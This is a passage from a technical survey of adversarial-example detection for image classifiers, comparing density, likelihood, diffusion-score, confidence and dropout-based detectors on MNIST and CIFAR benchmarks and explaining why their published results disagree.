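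A clean 7 in a rare style has a low density under every score that measures only how common an input is. Density-ratio estimation avoids penalizing it automatically, because it compares two densities:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{clean}}(x)}{p_{\text{adv}}(x)}$$

Suppose the rare 7 has a density of 0.001 among clean inputs and 0.0001 among adversarial ones. The ratio is 10, so the detector accepts it. Another input has a clean density of 0.02, which is 20 times as high, but an adversarial density of 0.08. Its ratio is 0.25, so the detector treats it as suspicious.

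We can estimate the ratio of clean to adversarial density without estimating the two densities separately. If we train a classifier on equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs and it outputs a well-calibrated probability $d$ that an input is clean, the ratio is $d/(1-d)$. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 4. The logistic regressions that combine the layers in the LID and Mahalanobis detectors therefore estimate a density ratio too, although from only a handful of scores rather than the whole input.

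By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, thresholding the exact ratio gives the highest possible true positive rate at any given false positive rate. But this holds only for the attack described by the denominator, $p_{\text{adv}}$. When attackers change their method, $p_{\text{adv}}$ changes too, and the old ratio is no longer guaranteed to give the best test.

### Likelihood in pixel space

The distance measurements by Stutz and colleagues left open whether a generative model would assign adversarial photographs a low likelihood. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, had already tested this on CIFAR-10 with a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it, row by row. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

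$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

They trained the model on clean images only, without any information about the classifier or the attacks. To judge a new input, they count how many of the $N$ training images have a likelihood no higher than the input's. If that number is $T$, the input gets the p-value

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

With 50,000 training images, an input that ranks above only 499 of them gets a p-value of about 0.01. If new clean images resemble the training images, their p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rejecting every input below 0.05 should reject about 5% of them. The p-values of the CIFAR-10 test images were spread almost evenly.

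Song and colleagues then changed the test images by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 3%, and the likelihoods fell systematically. The p-values of FGSM and BIM examples were concentrated near zero. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples are less distorted, and their p-values deviated less from uniform. So, for photographs too, ordinary adversarial examples tend to have a low likelihood.

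The paper describes these likelihoods as several orders of magnitude lower than those of clean images, but a gap of that size is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an attack makes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image harder to predict by an average of a hundredth of a bit, the likelihood of the whole image falls by a factor of almost two billion. An input's rank by likelihood among clean images is more informative.

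Randomly perturbed images also scored low, as expected from the geometry of random noise, although the random changes did not harm the classifier's accuracy in the same way. Song and colleagues treat random perturbation as the weakest of their attacks, so they list it among those their method detects especially well. For a detector of adversarial examples, however, these detections are false alarms. Half of the harmless images in Feinman and colleagues' tests contained noise, and a detector based on pixel likelihood would probably have rejected many of them.

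Song and colleagues mainly used the likelihood to clean up images before classifying them, rather than to detect adversarial ones. Their defence changes each pixel slightly to make the image more probable. They report that this raised accuracy against the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70%. False alarms matter less here, because the defence cleans up a noisy image instead of rejecting it.

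### When unfamiliar images look more likely

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper concludes that likelihoods alone can't identify a model's training data or similar inputs, and that the models seem to capture low-level statistics rather than what a picture shows. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) adds that unfamiliar data get higher likelihoods particularly when they are "simpler" than the training data.

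Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute this to the difference between the region of highest density and the region where samples fall, called the typical set. For example, if 3,072 numbers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but samples practically never fall near that point. Nearly all of them lie about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, away from it, because there is so much more space further out.

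PixelDefend's p-value would be 1 for the all-zero point, because the point's likelihood exceeds that of every training sample. Nalisnick and colleagues propose testing instead whether an input's likelihood is close to the model's likelihoods for its training data, so the test rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. This test detected the unfamiliar datasets in several of the difficult cases.

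These findings concern unfamiliar datasets and don't contradict Song and colleagues' results on adversarial examples. Both make sense if the likelihood depends largely on how smooth an image is. Small adversarial changes and random noise make neighbouring pixels harder to predict, while images of house numbers are mostly plain surfaces. If so, PixelDefend's score measures fine-grained irregularity more than distance from natural images.

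### Scores from diffusion models

Better generative models haven't removed the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and again found higher likelihoods for SVHN. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) found the same in pixel space, but the likelihood was more useful when computed on features from a classifier's second-to-last layer. These experiments tested unfamiliar data rather than attacks, but they suggest working in feature space, as most of the earlier detectors do.

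Diffusion models also offer a quantity other than the likelihood. In this literature, "score" means the gradient of the log-density,

$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

which points in the direction in which an image would become more probable fastest. In the example with variances 4 and 0.01, the shift of 2 along the first feature gives a gradient of length 0.5, and the shift of 0.5 along the second gives one of length 50. An image slightly off a thin surface should therefore have a long gradient pointing back towards it.

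*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) credits Yoon and colleagues with establishing in 2021 that the length of this gradient separates adversarial from clean images. It also notes that the exact gradient is often intractable for images, so in practice a detector must use a network's estimate. Gradient length is also subject to the typical-set problem. In the example with 3,072 numbers, the length is zero at the all-zero point and about 55 for ordinary samples, so a detector that rejects only long gradients would accept the all-zero point.

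*Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) uses a diffusion model to turn each image into noise and back, then trains a binary classifier to distinguish the transformed adversarial images from the transformed clean ones. It doesn't compute a density. The paper reports that this transformation makes detection easy. But because the classifier learns from adversarial examples, a good result could reflect traces of the particular attacks as well as a general departure from the manifold.

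### What each score needs

All these scores compare an input with clean data, but they differ in where they make the comparison and what they require:

| Score | Space | Compares the input with | Learns from adversarial examples? | Main work per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | last hidden layer | predicted class | no | distance to every training image in one class |
| LID | all layers | random batch of clean images | yes, to weigh the layers | distance to 100 images per layer |
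| Mahalanobis | several layers | closest class | yes, to weigh the layers | one distance per class and layer, plus gradients |
| Neighbour agreement | all layers | labels of nearest training images | no | search through the training set at each layer |
| Density ratio | pixels or features | clean and adversarial data | yes | one pass through a trained model |
| PixelCNN rank | pixels | all training images | no | one pass through a generative model |
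| Diffusion gradient | pixels | all training images | no | at least one pass through a diffusion model |

These detectors need adversarial examples for training mostly because they combine several layers. A Mahalanobis distance at a single layer requires only clean data. Combining layers requires a weight for each one, and both Ma et al. and Lee et al. learned these weights from attacked images. The LID detector on CIFAR-10 has 26 weights, so it can fit particular attacks more closely than the two-score detector of 2017.

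In the worst cases, a detector trained on one attack usually ranks adversarial images from another as less suspicious than clean ones. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the density and confidence detector had an AUC of 16.2% on BIM after training on FGSM. LID usually performed better, but with the ResNet on CIFAR-100 its AUC on BIM fell from 96.9% to 55.8%, close to chance, while Mahalanobis's AUC fell only from 96.9% to 96.4%. Mahalanobis had its largest drop on DeepFool, where its AUC with the ResNet on SVHN fell from 95.7% to 72.2%.

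The scores also differ in how much storage they need. For 512 features and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, kernel density requires storing 25.6 million numbers. Mahalanobis requires only ten class means and one matrix, or about 267,000 numbers. But the matrix grows with the square of the number of features, so the method can require a lot of memory on large networks.

### The 2018 detectors in 2026

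Researchers still use the Mahalanobis detector as a baseline. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes the detector in its comparisons and repeats the original reasoning that adversarial changes typically push inputs away from the natural data manifold.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested the Mahalanobis score on heavily altered CIFAR-10 images. With the false positive rate set at 5%, it detected all of them, while the network's confidence detected none. The changes had an L2 norm of about 12, more than five times the average for BIM-B in the 2017 tests on the same dataset, so the result is weak evidence of how well the Mahalanobis score detects small changes.

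The Mahalanobis detector did less well on medical images. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared it with a new method based on adding noise to radiological images. Mahalanobis was less accurate on all three networks and rejected more clean images. For one network, a vision transformer, the paper used only one layer because the full method required too much computation. That may have put Mahalanobis at a disadvantage, but it also did worse on the other two networks, where the paper used three layers.

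*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) provides the most direct comparison of LID and Mahalanobis with a newer related method. The new method keeps the Mahalanobis distance but estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class instead of one for all classes. Each matrix combines a part that all classes share with a part specific to the class. To reduce the influence of outliers, one version of the method fits the distribution to the subset of training images whose features are most tightly clustered, and another discards individual feature values that look wrong.

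They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, all from 2017 or earlier. In the simpler settings, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10, it matched or exceeded both older detectors. In the harder ones, such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-100, it did worse than the standard Mahalanobis detector from 2018.

Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is that estimating many covariance matrices together becomes unstable when there are many features and classes. On CIFAR-100, their method has to estimate a class-specific part for each of 100 classes from 500 training images each, whereas Lee and colleagues estimate a single matrix from all 50,000. Robust estimation may also have had little benefit because the training images in these datasets are mostly free of the contamination it guards against.

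## Can a model's confidence reveal an adversarial input?

Density and distance scores need clean data to compare an input with, but a classifier's confidence is part of its output. The simplest detector therefore rejects any input whose largest softmax probability is below a threshold. It assumes that confidence is lower on inputs that don't resemble the training data. Its success against an attack depends mainly on how far the attacker moves the input past the decision boundary.

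### From a tie to near certainty

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the two logits:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

A Carlini-Wagner example made with κ at zero has a gap close to 0 between its two largest logits, unlike most clean images, so its confidence is at most about 50%. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), a network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 94.9% on clean test images. A threshold of 60% should therefore catch nearly all of these adversarial examples and reject few clean images. But if the attacker continues until the gap is 3, the network is about as confident on the altered image as on an average clean one, and at a gap of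 10 it is more confident than on many clean images.

Some detectors use the entropy of the class probabilities instead of confidence:

$$H = -\sum_i F(x)_i \log_2 F(x)_i$$

Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. If two classes get 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one class gets 50% and nine others share the rest equally, the confidence is the same but the entropy is 2.6 bits. The distinction doesn't help with high-confidence examples, because when one class has nearly all the probability, the entropy is close to zero however the rest is divided.

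Hein and colleagues tested a confidence threshold against PGD, which ran for 80 steps and could change each CIFAR-10 pixel by up to 0.1. PGD keeps raising the network's error after the label has flipped, which usually makes the network more confident in the wrong class. Average confidence on the altered CIFAR-10 images rounded to 100.0%. The AUC was 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% on MNIST.

An AUC as low as 3.4% means the opposite rule, rejecting inputs with very high confidence, would have worked well against this attack. But that rule would accept the low-confidence examples that the ordinary rule catches. Malinin and Gales mention a two-sided rule that accepts only inputs whose uncertainty is close to a typical value. An attacker can get past this rule too by stopping at a typical confidence, which in a two-class problem could mean a gap of about 3.

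### Why networks can be sure far from the data

Hein and colleagues also proved that, under a mild condition, ReLU networks become more confident far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If you multiply an input by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit.

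Suppose the two logits in that last region are $0.3\alpha + 1$ and $0.1\alpha + 4$. They are equal at α = 15. At α = 65 the first is larger by 10, so the network is 99.995% confident, and its confidence approaches 100% as α grows. The proof covers almost every starting input, provided that no region has two classes whose logits change at the same rate in every direction. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

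Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant before the softmax, only delays the effect. With a constant of 10, the network in the example reaches the same confidence at α = 515.

The softmax function alone doesn't cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence is low there for radial basis function networks, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels centred on the training points. Far from all these points, every kernel is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of ten classes gets a probability of about 10%.

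The theorem doesn't apply directly to images because their pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues tested networks on random noise images. They scaled each image until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, and then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the MNIST noise images and 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 ones. Networks can therefore be confident about meaningless inputs even when the pixel values are valid.

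Adversarial examples, however, are close to clean images, so a result about distant inputs can't explain them.

### How many images does a network find convincing?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli measured how far a network's perceptual manifolds extend. A perceptual manifold is the set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to one class. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of a class such as "cat", until that probability exceeds 90%.

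They then estimate the dimension of the resulting samples in two ways. The participation ratio measures how many directions share the samples' overall variance. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, then

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 10 when ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none. If one of the ten has ten times the variance of each of the other nine, the ratio falls to 3.3.

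The second measure uses each sample's two nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is $1/2^d$. That is one half on a line but about one in a million in 20 dimensions, where the two distances are usually almost equal. We can therefore estimate the dimension from the ratios of these distances across all samples. With too few samples the estimate is too low, so for the network's sets it is a lower bound.

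For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 dimensions for each class's set and about 10 for natural images of one class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network's sets and about 20 for natural images. The gap was even larger for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, where the sets had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions at a confidence threshold of 80%, compared with about 20 for natural images.

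These numbers indicate how far each set extends in different directions. The strict dimension of every such set is the full 3,072, because a sufficiently small change in any direction leaves the confidence above 90%. The starting noise varies equally in all directions, so samples that stay close to it will have a high participation ratio. The result of 3,060 suggests that a small change to almost any noise image can make the network confidently classify it as a cat, but it doesn't mean that the network classifies most unchanged noise that way.

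The same seems to hold for photographs. When Salvatore and colleagues started from natural images of other classes, the distance to the "truck" set was consistently slightly shorter than from noise.

They propose that adversarial examples exist because these sets extend so widely that every image is close to every class. If so, networks that are harder to fool should have lower-dimensional sets. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly under attack, ranged from 0% to over 70%. Both measures of dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, but even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. The squared distance from random noise to the sets was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones.

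Their explanation predicts this correlation, but the correlation doesn't establish that high dimension causes the vulnerability. The fixed 90% threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on images they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95%. The threshold therefore selects unusually convincing images for a robust network but fairly ordinary ones for a standard network.

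For a standard network, confidence above 90% is very weak evidence that an input is on the data manifold. Nearly all the directions in which the set of such high-confidence inputs extends lead away from natural images.

Confidence can still be useful when nobody has searched for an input that the model classifies with high confidence. In Hein and colleagues' tests, thresholding the CIFAR-10 network's confidence separated photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 85.0%, but the AUC was 3.4% on PGD examples.

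### Asking the same network many times

Dropout uncertainty, the score that Feinman and colleagues paired with density, doesn't rely on a single answer. Networks normally use dropout only during training, but their detector leaves it on and classifies the same image $T$ times, with $T = 50$ in their tests. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the list of class probabilities from the $i$-th pass, the uncertainty is

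$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \|\hat{y}_i\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i\right\|^2$$

This is the variance of the class probabilities, summed over the classes. Suppose half the passes assign 100% probability to the digit 5 and the other half assign 100% to the digit 3. The first term is 1, the second is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the uncertainty is 0.5. If every pass assigns 50% to each digit, both terms are 0.5 and the uncertainty is zero. The score measures disagreement between passes, so a network gets the lowest possible score if it outputs the same probabilities on every pass, even when those probabilities are evenly split.

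Feinman and colleagues compared each adversarial image with its clean original. The table shows how often uncertainty rose and density fell, in per cent:

| Attack | Uncertainty rose, MNIST | Uncertainty rose, CIFAR-10 | Density fell, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| BIM-A | 99.2 | 83.4 | 76.4 |
| BIM-B | 60.7 | 4.0 | 98.8 |
| JSMA | 98.7 | 93.5 | 91.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L0) | 98.5 | 92.9 | 92.4 |

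On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for most images when BIM stopped at the boundary, but for only 4.0% when it continued well past it. Switching off a few units can return an image near the boundary to its original class, but an image far beyond the boundary keeps its wrong label. Density fell for almost all of the images far beyond the boundary, so the two scores complemented each other in this case.

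This makes it look odd that dropout uncertainty alone had an AUC of 97.3% against BIM-B on CIFAR-10 in Ma and colleagues' comparison. The likely explanation is that a detector trained on BIM-B examples can learn to treat unusually low uncertainty as suspicious. But that rule would do badly against BIM-A, which usually raises uncertainty, so a defender would need to know in advance how far the attacker will perturb the input.

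Carlini and Wagner tested dropout uncertainty as a detector, using 30 passes through the network. On MNIST it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples while rejecting less than 1% of clean images. When they ran their own L2 attack without adapting it to the detector, it caught 75% of examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, though they don't give a false positive rate for CIFAR-10. They considered it the only one of the ten detectors they examined that was not completely broken, although an attacker who knew about it could still evade it with more distortion.

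In 2018, Malinin and Gales got a much worse result on CIFAR-10, using FGSM, BIM and MIM (BIM with momentum). They compared the entropy of an ordinary network with a dropout score that also measures disagreement between passes. The two performed almost identically. Both caught FGSM examples, but BIM and MIM succeeded more than 90% of the time, even with small changes to the images.

They counted an attack as successful if it changed the label and passed the detector. They set the detector's threshold so that the attack's success rate equalled the share of clean images it rejected. A success rate above 90% therefore means that the detector rejected over 90% of clean images and still let over 90% of attacks through.

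The two sets of results are compatible if the point at which an attack stops matters most. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops near the decision boundary unless the attacker raises κ, whereas Malinin and Gales ran BIM and MIM for ten steps whether or not the label had already changed. Dropout's good results against attackers unaware of the detector therefore seem to depend on those attackers having no reason to go further past the boundary.

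### Adding noise to the image

A related test varies the input instead of the network. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) proposes adding random noise to many copies of an image and observing how the logits move. The idea is that an adversarial change is finely tuned to one image, so noise partly undoes it and moves the logits back towards the true class.

Suppose an altered 5 has logits of 10 for "3" and 8 for "5", and the averages over its noisy copies are 8.5 and 9. The logit for "5" minus the logit for "3" has risen by 2.5, from −2 to 0.5. If this difference rises by 0.3 on average for clean 3s, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the altered image's rise is 4.4 standard deviations above that average. The test flags the image and can also suggest that its true label is 5. On CIFAR-10, the paper shows a clear separation between the standardized scores of clean and adversarial images.

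This test measures how the logit gap changes under noise rather than how large it is, so unlike a confidence threshold, it could in principle catch an adversarial example with a large gap. But it relies on adversarial changes being fragile under noise. An attacker can look for a change that survives noise by averaging the attack's objective over noisy copies of the input.

Within months, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) reported a way to bypass the test. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes an attack, designed with knowledge of the test, that exposed the test's flaws by using PGD with a custom objective. According to the study behind that attack, people often wrongly assume that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them. The clear separation on CIFAR-10 therefore depended on the attacks used in the original paper and does not hold for adversarial examples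 in general.

### Training a network to be unsure

The detectors described so far use the trained network unchanged. Another approach is to train the network to have low confidence wherever high confidence isn't justified.

During training, Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point where the network was most confident, then trained the network to be unsure there. On CIFAR-10, the AUC for detecting noise images that an attacker had optimised for high confidence rose from 3.5% to 99.9%, while the error rate on clean images stayed about the same. For adversarial examples made from real images, the AUC rose only from 3.4% to 51.2%, which is about chance level. With the same training, the AUC for adversarial examples was 77.8% on SVHN and 26.7% on CIFAR-100.

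Malinin and Gales used Prior Networks, which can express two kinds of doubt. Instead of a single list of class probabilities, a Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible list is. It has one positive number $\alpha_c$ per class, and the predicted probability of a class is its share of the total:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

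With three classes, the values (100, 100, 100) and (1, 1, 1) both give each class a probability of one third, so an ordinary softmax output would be the same for both. The first set indicates high confidence that the image is ambiguous. The second makes every list of probabilities equally plausible, which is appropriate for an image unlike any in the training data.

Malinin and Gales trained the network to give concentrated distributions for CIFAR-10 images and flat ones for CIFAR-100 images. The BIM and MIM attacks still reached a success rate of 80%. When the researchers also trained the network to give flat distributions for FGSM examples, the peak success rate fell to 15%. With their choice of threshold, the detector would also reject 15% of clean images at that point.

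Malinin and Gales then tested an informed attack, which tries to swap the values of the two most likely classes and leave the rest of the distribution unchanged. It produced the target class in almost 100% of cases on an ordinary network but in only about 40% on the Prior Network trained with FGSM examples. This is encouraging, but the attack ran for at most 100 steps, and all three attacks limit the largest change to any pixel, as FGSM does. Malinin and Gales call for tests with stronger attacks.

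The most thorough evaluation of this approach comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the correct label for every change up to a limit ε, and leaves its behaviour beyond ε open. Their version makes the network less sure as the change grows. For an image with label $y$ and a change δ, the network should output

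$$\tilde{y} = \lambda \cdot \text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and onehot($y$) gives the correct label a probability of 100%. With ten classes, the target confidence falls from 100% for the clean image to 41% for a change of a tenth of ε, and to about 10% for half of ε. At ε all classes are equally likely. The hope is that the network will remain unsure beyond ε and against other kinds of change.

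They set the confidence threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Then they ran seven kinds of attack with many restarts, several of which maximised confidence in a wrong class, and kept the most damaging result for each image. The table gives the percentage error rate among CIFAR-10 images that passed the threshold. Both kinds of adversarial training used only L-infinity changes up to 0.03.

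| Network or detector | L-infinity 0.03 | L-infinity 0.06 | L2 of 2 | 10 pixels | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 7.4 |
| Adversarial training | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 74.4 | 15.5 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 23.0 | 6.7 |
| LID | 99.0 | 99.2 | 70.6 | 47.0 | 4.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 94.1 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 49.8 | 4.9 |

Confidence-calibrated training did much better than ordinary adversarial training against L2 and few-pixel attacks not used in its training, and it reduced accuracy on clean images less. But it did slightly worse against L-infinity changes of 0.03, where more than two thirds of the answers it accepted were wrong. The corresponding error was 39.1% on SVHN, compared with 56.0% for adversarial training, and 7.4% on MNIST, compared with 1.7%.

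The LID and Mahalanobis results are striking because Stutz and colleagues did not tailor their attacks to either detector. They used only two versions of PGD, one of which maximised confidence in a wrong class.

The figures for the confidence-calibrated network may be too favourable. Gradient attacks rely on the slope of the confidence, which this training makes almost flat near the limit ε. On SVHN, the best single attack produced an error of 23.6%, and combining all the attacks and restarts raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, combining them raised the error only from 52.1% to 56.0%. Because the extra attempts still found many new failures in the confidence-calibrated network, a longer search would probably find more.

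Stutz and colleagues also started attacks from random noise, altering it slightly to maximise the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, 83.3% of these images passed the ordinary network's confidence threshold, and none passed the confidence-calibrated network's. Like Hein and colleagues' results, this suggests that high confidence far from the data comes largely from ordinary training, and that training can correct it. Adversarial examples are a harder problem because they lie next to clean images on which the network has to be confident. With ε at 0.03, confidence has to fall from nearly 100% to 10% as pixels change by at most about eight of the 255 brightness levels, and this has to happen around every image, including those outside the training set.

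## How often do adversarial inputs look as typical as clean ones?

A density or confidence score can reveal an attack only if adversarial inputs tend to get different scores from clean ones. In 2017, two teams tested this on CIFAR-10 with the same kernel density score. Both used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, but their results were nearly opposite.

### Two measurements that disagree

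Feinman and colleagues found that adversarial images usually had a lower density than their originals. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, this was true in 92.4% of cases. In 90.4% of cases, Carlini-Wagner images had a lower density than images with the same number of randomly flipped pixels, so random noise doesn't explain the drop.

When Carlini and Wagner made the same comparison with their own attack, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time. The detector compares each image with training images of the class the network predicts. By this measure, most of the altered images were more typical of the wrong class than their originals were of the right one.

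This 80% puts a ceiling on what the detector can do. Suppose its threshold rejects 1% of the original images. If an adversarial image has a higher density than its original, the detector can reject it only if it also rejects the original, which happens for at most 1% of images. Even if the detector catches all of the remaining 20%, we get

$$\text{TPR} \leq 20\% + \text{FPR}$$

or at most 21% in this case. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the detector can't work on CIFAR-10, and for their attack and network that is fair.

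The 92.4% doesn't guarantee good detection in the same way. If clean images vary widely in density and an attack lowers each image's density only slightly, nearly every pair will show a drop, but the detector will do little better than chance.

### What could explain the difference

The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Feinman and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
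| Form of the Carlini-Wagner attack | L0 (few pixels) | L2 |
| Average L2 distortion | 2.70 | roughly 0.2 |
| Network | 12-layer convolutional network | ResNet |
| Accuracy on clean images | 82.6% | 91.5% |
| Density below the original's | 92.4% | about 20% |

Carlini and Wagner don't give the distortion for this comparison. The figure of 0.2 comes from their other CIFAR-10 experiments, where distortion averaged 0.17 in one and about 0.22 in another. Neither paper tests which difference reversed the result, so any explanation is an inference.

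The form of the attack may affect how typical an adversarial input looks. The L0 version changes a few pixels a lot, which could produce unusual activations because isolated extreme pixels are rare in photographs. The L2 version instead spreads a faint change over the whole image.

Feinman and colleagues' other attacks give little evidence that the size of the distortion explains how often an attack lowers the density. FGSM had almost the same average distortion as the Carlini-Wagner attack, 2.74, and lowered the density least often, in 70.1% of cases. BIM-B, the version of BIM that continues well past the decision boundary, had a smaller distortion of 2.14 but lowered the density in 98.8% of cases. None of their attacks had a distortion as small as 0.2, so very small changes could still have a different effect.

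The choice of network is a more likely explanation. Lee and colleagues, who also used a ResNet, combined density with confidence and got an AUC of only 55.9% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, while Ma and colleagues got 91.4% from density alone on a different network. But these two studies differed in other ways too. Carlini and Wagner also don't report their bandwidth, and changing the bandwidth can reverse the order of two density scores.

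Two other possibilities are easier to dismiss. Carlini and Wagner's printed formula lacks a minus sign, but the same error in their code should have made the detector fail on MNIST, and it worked there. They also seem to have attacked every test image, including the 8.5% that the network already misclassified. Leaving those out could lower the 80% figure by at most two percentage points, to 78%.

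On MNIST, Feinman and colleagues found that the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered an input's density in 98.4% of cases, and Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the detector catches their attack there. They suggest that the detector in effect classifies MNIST digits by their nearest neighbours in feature space, and note that a similar classifier had already resisted attacks on that dataset.

### Off the manifold but typical in feature space

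Suppose all the data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, with one class at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). A network computes a single feature,

$$\phi(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$$

and predicts the second class if the feature is positive. A clean point at (−1, 0) has a feature value of −1. If an attacker raises $x_2$ by 0.2, the value becomes −1 + 2 = 1, the same as for a clean point at (1, 0).

The altered point has left the data manifold at a right angle and is still about 2 away from every clean point of the class the network now predicts. Yet any score that depends only on the feature is the same for this point and (1, 0), whatever the bandwidth. A detector that measured distance from the line in the original space would easily catch the altered point.

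An attacker who doesn't know about the detector would still go in this direction, because the feature responds ten times as strongly to $x_2$ as to $x_1$, so moving off the line is the shortest way to change the prediction. But such an attacker doesn't control where along the way the attack stops. The next table shows what happens to the point as $x_2$ rises, assuming that the gap between the two logits is three times the feature value and that the density score has a bandwidth of 0.5.

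| $x_2$ | Feature value | Confidence in the wrong class | Density under that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.1 | 57% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 99.8% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 99.999% | below $10^{-15}$ |

As an attack moves an input further into the wrong class, the classifier's confidence in that class keeps rising, but density rises and then falls. An attack that stops at the decision boundary leaves the input short of that class's training data, and one that continues for too long moves it past that data.

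### High confidence is not high density

Feinman and colleagues' results for BIM-B on CIFAR-10 look like the bottom row of that table. Dropout uncertainty rarely rose, yet density fell for 98.8% of the images. The attack pushed the images deep into the region the network assigns to the wrong class, but away from that class's training images.

Confidence measures how far an input is from a tie between classes, while density measures how close it is to known examples. A density score can therefore detect a high-confidence adversarial example that a confidence threshold would never reject.

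The distance an attack must go to overshoot the wrong class's training data depends on the dataset and network. On MNIST, density fell for 98.0% of images when BIM stopped at the boundary and for 90.5% when it continued, apparently because going further moved some digits into that training data rather than past it.

### Overlapping clusters

Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, report that the features of adversarial examples form their own clusters, rather than scattering around the clean ones as one might expect if the examples simply fell short of a class or overshot it. These clusters overlap heavily with the clean ones. They regard this overlap as a fundamental limit on detectors that use distances in feature space, and trained a network that keeps the two kinds of cluster apart.

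The first experiment used a network that maps each MNIST digit to ten numbers, its features. Training pulled the features of each class towards a fixed centre for that class. The attack, a version of PGD, changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to bring the image's features as close as possible to the centre of a chosen wrong class. The altered digits came from nine classes and didn't look alike, but their features gathered near the target's centre.

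Much of this overlap arises because the attack minimised exactly the distance that a distance-based detector would measure, so we can infer little from it about attackers who ignore the detector. Joe and colleagues found similar overlaps in an ordinary classifier and in three existing detection methods, including LID, and these results are more relevant.

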